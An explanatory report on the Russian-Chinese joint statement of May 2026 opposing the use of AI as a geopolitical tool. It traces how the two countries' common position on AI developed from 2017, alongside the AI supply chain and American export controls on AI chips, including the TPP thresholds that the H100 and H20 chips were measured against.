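# The Russian-Chinese statement of May 2026 against the use of AI as a geopolitical tool

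## What a joint statement is, and how AI can give one state power over another

On 20 May 2026 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, signed a joint statement in Beijing that includes a paragraph on artificial intelligence (AI). In the English wording of the Russian state news agency TASS (*Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance*), the two countries promote AI "in the interests of universal development" and oppose its use "by individual states as a geopolitical tool to maintain a dominant position". The paragraph names no country, but analysts take "individual states" to mean the United States.

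How much the sentence matters depends on what kind of document it appears in and on whether one state can use AI as a tool against another at all.

### The Russian-Chinese joint statements

A joint statement is a political text on which two governments agree. It records positions and intentions, and creates no legal duties unless its terms provide for them. Russian and Chinese leaders have signed such texts since the 1990s, and in recent years each of their yearly summits has produced at least one. Because both presidents sign the same text, officials have to agree on every line beforehand. Each government then publishes it in its own language, so the wording can differ slightly. For example, a translation from the Russian has "dominant position" where one from the Chinese has "hegemonic position". The 2026 statement is 9,935 words long, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Trump unlikely to welcome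 Putin–Xi joint statement* (2026). It covers subjects from nuclear security to Taiwan, and only a very small part of it concerns AI.

*No change in course* (Bogusz and Rodkiewicz, 2026) reports that at the same summit the two sides also extended their 2001 Treaty of Good-Neighbourliness and Friendly Cooperation for another five years. According to the Chinese account in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi & Putin Outline Shared Vision for Multipolarity*, Xi credited that treaty with laying the foundation of the relationship "in legal form". A joint statement gives neither side anything comparable to invoke. In March 2023, for example, both countries declared that they would not deploy nuclear weapons beyond their borders. Within days Russia moved to station part of its arsenal in Belarus, and China made no significant response.

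That episode comes from *A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (Przychodniak, 2025), a Polish Institute of International Affairs study that compares the Chinese texts of the statements from 2022 to 2025. Przychodniak nonetheless takes the statements seriously, because ministries, security bodies and armed forces in both countries work from them. The two governments also want others to read them. In June 2024 their ambassadors sent that year's statement to the UN Secretary-General, and it became a UN document, *Letter dated 4 June 2024* (United Nations, 2024).

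Because the statements keep much the same structure each year, analysts treat a change in wording as evidence of a change in position. In 2022, Russia and China expressed only general opposition to Taiwanese independence. In 2023 and 2024, Russia added support for "Chinese measures" to protect China's territorial integrity, which Przychodniak reads as acceptance of possible military action. Both governments opposed sanctions vaguely at first and called them illegal only from 2024. Omissions count too. The 2023 text supported the denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula, but the 2024 text omitted that passage.

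The method is better at showing that something changed than at explaining why. Przychodniak suggests that the 2024 statement may have left out democracy because the subject mattered less in American politics, especially in view of Donald Trump's second term. But Putin and Xi signed that statement on 16 May 2024, almost six months before Trump won the election. Any motive given for the AI sentence in the 2026 statement is likewise an inference.

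### The AI supply chain

A state has leverage over another when it can withhold something the other needs, and AI involves many such things. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the production of AI into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and records which countries take part in each. It distinguishes where suppliers have their headquarters from where production takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through factories and other operations on its territory. Neither kind of participation proves that a country's government controls anything.

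**Chip design.** Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, chips from the American company Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI compute (the processing power available for this work), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. China's main chip designer is Huawei. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

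The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that do this. That makes the machines a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that whoever governs them can cut others off. Rebecca Patterson of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the holders of chokepoints may profit more from AI than the countries that build the best models. A Chinese digest of her essay, 数字经济发展评论's *AI时代的“霍尔木兹海峡”* (2026), likens these chokepoints to the Strait of Hormuz in its title. Besides ASML, it lists Taiwan's chip foundry, Japanese makers of materials and the energy producers of the Middle East.

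**Fabrication.** That foundry, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, though it began operating additional capacity in the United States in 2025. A finished chip also needs memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the parts into one unit, and both are in short supply. New factories take years to build. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute and concludes that scarcity gives the United States greater leverage. China also has some leverage at this stage. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of the rare earths needed for semiconductors at about 90% and reports that more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials come from China.

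The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Companies now produce more than nine in ten notable AI models. By Stanford HAI's count, OpenAI released 19 in 2025, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Some developers sell access to models they keep on their own servers. Others, including many Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt.

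**Applications** are the programs and services that people use, and no country has comparable control over them. Patterson notes that a state with little research of its own can still gain by adopting AI quickly, as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have done. The Chinese digest lists rapid deployment in manufacturing among China's strengths. But China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

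No state controls the whole AI supply chain. The United States is strongest in chip design, data centres and models, but it depends on chip factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. States depend on one another to different degrees. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors.

### Weaponized interdependence

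The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the standard account of how a state turns such a position into power. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) argued that as networks grow, some points gather far more connections than others. Many scholars of globalisation had expected economic networks to disperse power instead, because everyone would come to depend on everyone else. In finance and information, the busiest hubs lie mostly in the United States and a few other states. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the resulting condition as one in which an actor can exploit its place in a network for "a bargaining advantage over others".

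According to Farrell and Newman, a state can exploit a central hub on its territory only if it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions and norms that allow it to use that jurisdiction against outsiders. It can then gather valuable information by observing what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and deny adversaries access to the network (the "chokepoint effect").

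SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment messages, illustrates both. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under sanctions. Farrell and Newman examined SWIFT and the internet because American jurisdiction and institutions differ between the two, and found that the outcomes matched their expectations. The two case studies show that the theory is plausible, and Farrell and Newman present them that way. They also warn that a state may overuse these tools and that its targets will respond.

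In AI, the chokepoint effect is easiest to see in hardware. A government can forbid the sale of chips, or of the machines that make them, and the buyer cannot quickly find a substitute. It can also order a cloud company to close a customer's account. The panopticon effect would work through the cloud and through models that run on their developers' servers. Foreign users' prompts, documents and code pass through those servers, and a government with jurisdiction may be able to demand that data. The theory fits open-weight models much less well. Once a foreign ministry or a bank has downloaded one and runs it on its own machines, the developer cannot see how it is used or switch it off.

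The United States shares part of its apparent leverage with allies. It can give orders to Nvidia directly, but for ASML and TSMC's plants in Taiwan it has to rely on the cooperation of other governments or on rules that apply outside its borders.

### Standards and dependence on models

Setting technical standards is one of the softer forms of influence, which involve no threat to cut anyone off. Standards are agreed specifications for how products must work, connect and pass tests. A country whose engineers write the specification can build its own companies' methods into it, and competitors elsewhere then bear the cost of adapting. Governments give standards a good deal of attention. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents and found that about a third of all references concerned just four of the 137 elements, one of which was standards and the bodies that govern AI. Russia and China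 have said in joint statements that they will cooperate in two of the main standards bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization. This influence works more slowly than export bans, and a standard has no effect until many other participants consent to it.

The other way is to make foreign users depend on one's models. If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries build their software around a foreign system, switching becomes expensive, and the supplier and its government gain a say over price, access and conditions of use. In the United States, some argue for selling more chips abroad on these grounds, because they expect American models and applications to follow the chips and secure lasting influence. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* disputes that models and applications will follow, arguing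 that a larger market share at one layer does not automatically bring a larger share at the next and sometimes has the opposite effect. This objection is strong, because a data centre with Nvidia chips can run a Chinese open-weight model perfectly well. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* likewise lists the idea that the United States can lock in other countries' dependence as one of the untested assumptions of American policy.

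Moscow and Beijing are not alone in viewing AI as an instrument of power between states. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published less than three weeks after the Beijing summit, assumes that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and urges democracies to pull ahead while they can.

### National shares of compute and models

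The most recent estimates of who has how much are the following.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |

Epoch AI bases its compute figures on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so trade data show where most of them go next, and Epoch AI adds the chips that China makes for itself. The American lead is growing, and the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the release. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of compute is much lower because many of them are weaker models.

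An older figure of 15% for China, still in circulation, is its share of the performance of known computing clusters in May 2025. Epoch AI placed about three-quarters of that performance in the United States. The difference between 15% and 10% therefore need not mean that China has lost ground. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about Chinese facilities is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting chips by location also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

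The count of models depends more on judgement. Epoch AI's staff select "notable" models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or frequent citation. Stanford HAI then assigns a model to every country where one of its authors works, so some count twice. South Korea came third in 2025 with five notable models. Other measures favour China, which leads in AI publications, citations and patents granted.

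The evidence on Russia is thin. Stanford HAI's chart of selected countries for 2025 includes some with a single notable model, such as France and Canada, but not Russia. A chart of compute in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts the combined share of all countries outside the United States, China and the European Union at 5%, which includes Russia's. The Russian government has stopped publishing its aggregate trade data, according to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2026), and the figures that are available are disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%* reports official figures showing a collapse in processor imports in 2024, but Russian companies did not recognise those figures.

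GZERO Media reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company sold Russian buyers more than 1,000 servers with H100 processors between April and August 2024. If each server held the usual eight processors, the buyers received about 8,000. That is about 0.05% of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI estimates to be equivalent to 17.1 million H100s.

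## 2017 to 2025: how Russia and China came to a common position on AI

Russia and China each had a position on AI for several years before they adopted a common one. In their joint statements of 2022 and 2023, they mentioned AI briefly and did not accuse anyone. In 2024 they began to complain about technological monopolies. They first used the phrase "geopolitical tool" in May 2025, a year before the Beijing summit.

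### Russia and the fear of a foreign monopoly

On 1 September 2017, in a televised lesson for the start of the school year, Putin told schoolchildren that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". It is his best-known remark on AI. His office expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). *Fortune* used the remark as its headline in Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017).

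In the same talk, however, Putin said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, according to Associated Press' *Putin* (2017). The news site GantNews also reported that he promised that, if Russia came to lead, it would make its AI available to other countries, as it already did with its nuclear technology. The comparison is less generous than it sounds, because foreign buyers of Russian reactors commonly depend on Russia for fuel and servicing for many years.

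At a Moscow conference in November 2019, Putin said that Russia should become "one of the global leaders" in AI, which he called a question of "Russia's place in the world". TASS reported that he also tied the goal to the country's defence.

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, Putin made a more specific complaint at the same annual conference about the foreign systems that dominated the market. The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival Dangerous Western AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that some Western search engines and generative models work in a "very selective, biased way" and sometimes "ignore and cancel" Russian culture. Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) reports that he also called them xenophobic and wanted models rooted in Russia's own traditional culture. Associated Press' *Putin to boost AI work in Russia to fight a Western monopoly* (2023)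 quotes him calling the "monopolistic dominance" of such foreign technology in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible".

In 2017 Putin had worried that one country might dominate all the others, but now he worried about the answers Russians would get from foreign AI models. A country well behind the leaders can address this by building its own model, which only has to be good enough for users at home. The ability to run key technology without depending on foreign suppliers is called technological sovereignty.

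A year later the Russian government was teaching the idea in schools. After Putin spoke about AI at the Valdai forum in November 2024, the education ministry rewrote that week's patriotic lesson for older pupils around his words, including his remark that AI is "impossible to ban". Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new ‘patriotic’ lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the ministry had never before changed the course mid-term because of a presidential speech.

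### China's plan of 2017 and its initiative of 2023

The Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, a few weeks before Putin's lesson. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition. It set targets for 2020 and 2025, and aimed for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Chinese diplomats cite the plan for another reason, its attention to the risks of AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in December 2024 that the plan had already recognised the "dual nature" of AI and the need to minimise its risks. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study of Chinese diplomacy from the University of Lodz in Poland, quotes the speech. The plan supports both accounts, since a government can want to lead a field and still regulate it. But China can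 hardly object to leadership as such when it has set a date for becoming the world's main centre of AI, and it has objected instead to countries using their lead to shut others out.

Xi turned that objection into a diplomatic programme on 18 October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, which Putin attended. Under its short list of principles, governments should respect one another's sovereignty, give developing countries a larger voice and discuss, within the UN, an international institution to govern AI. In the initiative, China also opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the global AI supply chain. Russia and China use "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions and trade restrictions that states impose without the UN Security Council's authorisation.

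The United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before. The initiative was probably not a response to that decision, because governments do not draft such texts in a day, but the first controls on these chips had already been in place for a year.

### The AI passages of four joint statements

AI appears only briefly in the Russian-Chinese joint statement of 4 February 2022. In the English version in USC's *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations* (2022), the two sides say in two sentences that they attach great importance to AI governance and are ready to discuss it further. These sentences are in the section on international security, just before the paragraphs on information security. The statement later lists AI among the subjects for cooperation in BRICS, which then consisted of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

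The same statement opposes "the abuse of export control policies" in a general list with power politics, bullying and sanctions, but does not connect it with AI. The United States introduced its controls on AI chips eight months later.

**March 2023.** The next statement came five months after those controls, but its passage on AI governance had shrunk to a single sentence. Dai and Nebenzia (2023) forwarded the text to the UN on behalf of China and Russia in *Letter dated 28 March 2023*. In the statement, the two countries again say they attach great importance to the subject, now described as "the regulation of artificial intelligence", and are ready to step up exchanges on it. The statement also lists AI, along with fifth-generation mobile networks and the low-carbon economy, as a field for new models of industrial cooperation.

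Most of what the two governments later wrote about AI was already in the 2023 text, outside its sentence on AI. They opposed restrictions on the development of information and communications technologies in the paragraph after that sentence, and "decoupling and supply chain disruption" in the passage on trade. An annex on economic cooperation up to 2030 is less defensive and sets the aim of ensuring "the technological leadership of Russia and China".

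The statement of 16 May 2024 was the first of the four to make an accusation about AI. The version circulated by the United Nations has two paragraphs on AI and a line on commercial cooperation. In one paragraph, Russia welcomes China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and China welcomes Russian guidelines on AI governance. The two governments also agree to set up regular consultations, work together on open-source technology, coordinate their positions when international bodies discuss regulation, and support each other's AI conferences.

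The other paragraph deals with security. It calls for "proper handling of the military application of AI" and lists five forums in which the two countries want to cooperate: the UN, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO, a Eurasian group to which both belong) and two international standards bodies. Russia and China also oppose the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to maliciously obstruct other countries' AI development and block the global AI supply chain.

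That sentence follows China's initiative of seven months earlier so closely that the wording very probably came from the Chinese side. Putin had been warning against monopolies since 2017 and had no reason to object to the wording. The statement also condemns "small yard, high fence" barriers, a phrase American officials used for their policy of strict controls on a small number of technologies.

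Putin and Xi signed the next statement in Moscow on 8 May 2025. The Chinese text, with an unofficial English translation, is in the *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). The main passage on AI, a long paragraph in the part about the international order, begins by supporting a central role for the UN in AI governance, with respect for national sovereignty, each country's laws and the UN Charter.

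*China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025), an English report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the new accusation that follows: machine learning helps all countries to develop and "should not become a geopolitical tool for certain countries to maintain hegemony", meaning lasting dominance over other states. The Chinese text also uses the narrower term "machine learning" here, although the rest of the paragraph is about AI. The two governments then oppose the politicisation of science and technology and "maliciously disrupting" the stability of the AI supply chain. The rest is mostly Russian support for Chinese projects, including a UN resolution, a plan for training developing countries in AI and a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation.

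| | February 2022 | March 2023 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological monopolies in AI | Absent | Absent | Opposed | Absent |
| AI supply chain | Absent | Absent | Opposes blocking it | Opposes disrupting its stability |
| UN role in AI | None given | None given | One of several forums | Central |
| Military use of AI | Absent | Absent | "Proper handling" | Absent |
| AI as a tool of hegemony | Absent | Absent | Absent | Opposed |

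The 2025 paragraph on AI no longer mentions technological monopolies, military uses, open-source technology, regular consultations between the two governments or Russia's guidelines on AI governance, all of which appeared in 2024. Its expressions of support are now mainly from Russia for Chinese initiatives.

Not all of these omissions marked a change of position. The two governments condemned unilateral coercive measures, including economic sanctions, in the paragraph immediately before the one on AI, and the abuse of export controls in a later passage on trade. They therefore kept the complaint about chips, but in more general terms. They also issued a separate statement on strategic stability the same day, so the absence of military AI from the main text does not prove that they had lost interest in it.

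Russia and China had long emphasized the UN's role in cybersecurity before they did the same for AI. In 2022 they reaffirmed the UN's "key role" in international information security, and in 2024 they called that role "leading", though for AI the UN was still only one of five forums. In 2025 they extended this language to AI. By then the General Assembly had backed a resolution proposed by China.

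The 2024 and 2025 statements both name the United States, but not in their paragraphs on AI. The 2024 text opposes American "hegemonic actions" in north-east Asia, and the 2025 text accuses the United States of "dual containment" of China and Russia. The omission from the AI paragraphs was therefore deliberate, and one likely reason is that other countries can endorse a general principle more easily than an accusation against the United States.

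### The UN and BRICS

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called AI a double-edged sword and wanted developing countries to have equal access to it. He also said leading companies should avoid developing risky technology, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*.

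Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, spoke more about the West. He accused it of having "no ethical qualms" about letting AI generate misanthropic statements on social networks. He also said that about 89% of Europeans had internet access, compared with only a quarter of people in low-income countries. He said governments had been slow to regulate digital technology developed by private companies and that this had to change. He acknowledged the risks of autonomous weapons but did not want the Council to duplicate talks under way elsewhere.

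In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI, both without a vote. The United States led the first, adopted on 21 March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China co-sponsored it. China led the second, adopted on 1 July, on international cooperation in building AI capacity, and the United States supported it. The texts overlap a good deal, but the American-led one puts more weight on safety and human rights, and the Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries acquire the technology. The Chinese-led resolution also calls for an open, fair and "non-discriminatory" business environment, wording that doesn't mention export controls but can be used to argue against them.

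China followed the resolution with more pointed language. On 26 September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told a meeting on AI capacity-building that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony or pursuing dominance", in the translation by Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło. Eight months later the joint statement with Russia made nearly the same point and added the word "geopolitical". The documents do not show who proposed the addition, but Wang's speech makes it likely that most of the 2025 wording, like that of 2024, came from Beijing.

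Fu Cong repeated the argument on 19 December 2024, when the Security Council discussed AI again in a meeting chaired by the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken. He said that AI should not become a tool for "waging wars and pursuing hegemony" and that the UN should be the main channel for governing it. He also opposed "small circles" of countries that write rules for everyone else, and the use of a technological advantage to hold back other countries' development.

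Russia's delegate told the meeting that the Security Council was not an appropriate place to discuss AI, because the Summit of the Future, a UN gathering three months earlier, had already outlined where the UN should deal with the subject. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* also records his warning against countries that impose rules on others while exempting themselves. He offered technical assistance to "the Global South and East" and said that algorithms should reflect the "cultural and national specifics of each civilization", which extended Putin's complaint of 2023 into a general principle.

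BRICS gave both governments a more sympathetic audience. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, the enlarged group's leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI. It gives the UN the central role, defends each state's right to regulate AI under its own laws and calls for fair access for developing countries. It is milder in tone than the Russian-Chinese text of May 2025. Russia and China had to agree the wording with other members, including Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates, which buy American technology and want to keep buying it. Later in July, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai.

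On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI with 40 members and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments and others. States had agreed on both in principle at the Summit of the Future, and the resolution creating them also passed without a vote. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is for discussion, so neither can bind a government.

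The consensus did not cover what these bodies might later become. Speaking for the United States at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Four months earlier, Russia and China had promised to support the UN's central role in governing it. The contrast suited both states, which wanted to present themselves to developing countries as defenders of the UN.

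### Differences between Russia and China

The two governments had different needs when they reached the common position. China is the second AI power and wants access to chips, markets and the bodies that set rules. Russia has far less to protect. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (2025), by the Russian scholars Pomozova and Litvak, cites an index for 2023 that placed Russia 19th in AI infrastructure and 39th in research, behind New Zealand and Greece. The paper adds that qualitative studies rate Russian specialists higher, especially in military projects.

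In their article, published in the Moscow foreign-policy journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, they write frankly about the weakness of Russian policy. Russia took up the ethics of AI later than the United States, the European Union and China, and its documents seem to them "more reactive than proactive". They see an opportunity for Russia in the debate over values, where it could gather states with similar views into an "ethical coalition", which does not require many chips.

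Pomozova and Litvak also find that Russian policy documents, like American and European ones, stress superiority in AI, while a paper the Chinese foreign ministry published in November 2022 stresses common understanding and the well-being of all mankind. They read the Chinese paper as a bid for leadership in AI ethics. The contrast is real but depends on which documents one compares. A foreign ministry writes for other governments, and China's 2017 development plan is as competitive as any Russian document.

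Russia puts more weight than China on speed in its approach to regulation. Under its national strategy, rules and ethical norms should not slow the development and use of AI, and Putin has promised to make Russia one of the easiest places in the world to develop it. China's public statements pair development with security, and its government issued a code of ethics in 2021. Russia also attaches more importance to culture, while China's arguments typically concern the gap between rich and poor countries. In November 2024, Xi warned the Group of 20 against letting AI become "a game for rich countries and the rich".

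Russia and China could still agree because each found its own concern in the shared text. Opposition to hegemony covered both Russia's fear of Western models and China's anger about restrictions on chips. The common position also required little of either country, because it criticised what others did with AI and placed no specific limit on Russian or Chinese programmes.

However, the statements of 2022 to 2025 give no test for when a lead in AI becomes hegemony. Both governments have declared that they want to be among the leaders in AI, and in 2023 they put the phrase "technological leadership" into a joint document. This is consistent with opposing hegemony if several states may lead as long as none dominates, which fits the multipolar world (an order with several centres of power) that both say they want. But an American official could reply that export controls protect a lead, and that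 China and Russia would do the same in that position.

### The dispute over vague principles

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło offer the most detailed criticism of China's part in this diplomacy. They collected 794 documents from Chinese diplomats at the UN in 2024 and 2025, coded the passages by theme and counted which themes occurred together. They conclude that the central feature of China's statements on AI is "the deliberate use of normative ambiguity". The diplomats constantly use terms such as fairness, inclusiveness and people-centred development but rarely define them.

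In their account, vague terms are useful because governments with very different political systems can all support them, and China gains allies without accepting enforceable legal standards. The speeches also leave out subjects on which China would be open to criticism, such as surveillance, data governance and algorithmic control at home. They suspect that China also prefers the UN partly for tactical reasons, since every state has one vote in the General Assembly and developing countries are in the majority.

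China defends broad principles as the only kind on which all countries can agree. Wang Yi argued in September 2024 that using "one's own values as the sole criterion" creates artificial divisions and hinders a common response to new problems. China's position paper for that year's General Assembly called for a governance framework with broad support, based on "full respect for national policies and practices". Its diplomats point to the consensus behind the July 2024 resolution as evidence that the method works. They also say that China acts on its principles. Within two months of the resolution, China and the UN Secretariat held a training workshop in Shanghai, attended by representatives of nearly 40 countries.

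The evidence supports the charge of vagueness better than the charge of intent. A count of themes can show that the speeches leave terms undefined, but not why. Vagueness has innocent explanations, since General Assembly resolutions are not normally binding and their sponsors need wide support. The American-led resolution of March 2024 also relied on broad terms. Pomozova and Litvak observe that none of the leading powers was negotiating a binding treaty on AI, because each feared that verification would benefit its competitors. The omission of surveillance is harder to excuse, because a government that asks others to agree on responsible AI could at least be expected to discuss the use for which it is most often criticised.

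The Polish study also indicates that the concern behind the "geopolitical tool" sentence was rare in what China said about AI at the UN. Among 412 cases in which AI occurred together with another theme, development accounted for 165 and governance for 121. Hegemony and the West accounted for only seven, or eight when the coders added references to the United States. The study gives two totals for that theme, 196 passages and 232, but the overlap with AI is tiny on either figure. China mostly presented AI to the UN as a matter of development, and opposition to hegemony became one of the main points about AI in the joint statement with Russia.

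## October 2022 to May 2026: American chip controls and the declared aim of AI dominance

The May 2026 statement does not list the measures that Russia and China object to. The best indication is their 2024 complaint about states that block the AI supply chain, which suggests that they mean the American export controls on advanced chips. Export controls are national rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to listed countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American rules for chips and has changed them almost every year since October 2022.

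### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The bureau issued the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip that combined high processing performance with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, met both thresholds. The bureau also restricted chip design software and chipmaking machines, and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

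The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could comply by reducing the connection speed. It sold Chinese customers two such chips, the A800 and the H800. The National Law Review reported that in October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection speed test and kept the previous year's performance threshold.

The revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), measures chips in two ways. Total processing performance (TPP) is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and the multiplication makes their speeds at different bit lengths comparable. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The bureau added it because a buyer could otherwise match a banned chip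 with a larger number of small ones.

A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Sellers can export a second tier of weaker chips to China if they notify the bureau and it raises no objection within 25 days.

For China and other countries under an American arms embargo, the bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also covers a wider group of countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, for which the bureau generally presumes approval. The presumption of denial applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they want to receive the chips. The bureau explained that Chinese firms had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

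TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and American law does not ordinarily govern a Taiwanese company's sales to a Chinese one. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to a foreign-made chip if it is bound for a listed destination or company and its maker used certain American software or technology, or a factory whose main equipment derives from them. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, all high-end chips in the world have some direct or indirect connection to the United States. Farrell and Newman had argued that a state needs jurisdiction over a hub to exploit it, and the United States used this rule to claim jurisdiction over factories in other countries.

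### Why the H100 needed a licence and the H20 did not

Nvidia's H100 was the leading chip for training AI models when the 2023 rule came out. On its product page, Nvidia gives a top rate of 3,958 trillion operations per second with eight-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip part of the calculation, and a footnote in Nvidia's data sheet explains that the rate is half as high without it. The rule counts only the lower rate:

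1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip runs at half the speed with sixteen-bit numbers, but the bit length doubles, so the result is the same. The chip's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, according to Nvidia (2022), so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Both figures are more than three times the limit.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the limits. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives the chip's eight-bit rate as 296 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Only 78 of the 144 processing blocks in the full H100 design are active, which suggests that the H20 uses the same piece of silicon. If so, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

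| Test in the 2023 rule | H100 (TPP 15,832, density 19.4) | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Licence: TPP of 4,800 or more | Meets it | Too slow |
| Licence: TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Meets it | Density too low |
| Notification: TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Above the range | Too slow by 32 |
| Notification: TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Above the range | Density too low |

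The H20 stays under the limit in the last test only because its silicon is so large. With the same performance on less than 740 square millimetres, its density would have been above 3.2. Density is calculated over the whole area, including the processing blocks that Nvidia had disabled, so those blocks still helped keep the chip under the limit.

Three weeks after the bureau announced the rule, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. It also reported that one of the new chips for China, the H20, was over 20% faster than the H100 at running a trained language model, which depends heavily on how quickly data moves in and out of memory. The H20 moves 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100 3.35. The bureau had set limits on calculation, which matters most for training, but not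 on memory speed. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, called on the government to block the chip on these grounds.

### A near-total ban for Russia

This arithmetic matters little for Russia. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States began requiring a licence to export to Russia anything in the electronics, computer and telecommunications categories of its control list, and refusing nearly all applications. Those categories include chips far less powerful than AI chips. One entry covers microprocessors with a clock rate above 25 megahertz, a speed ordinary personal computers passed around 1990. Exporters can generally send a chip that basic to China without a licence, unless the buyer is military or on an American blacklist.

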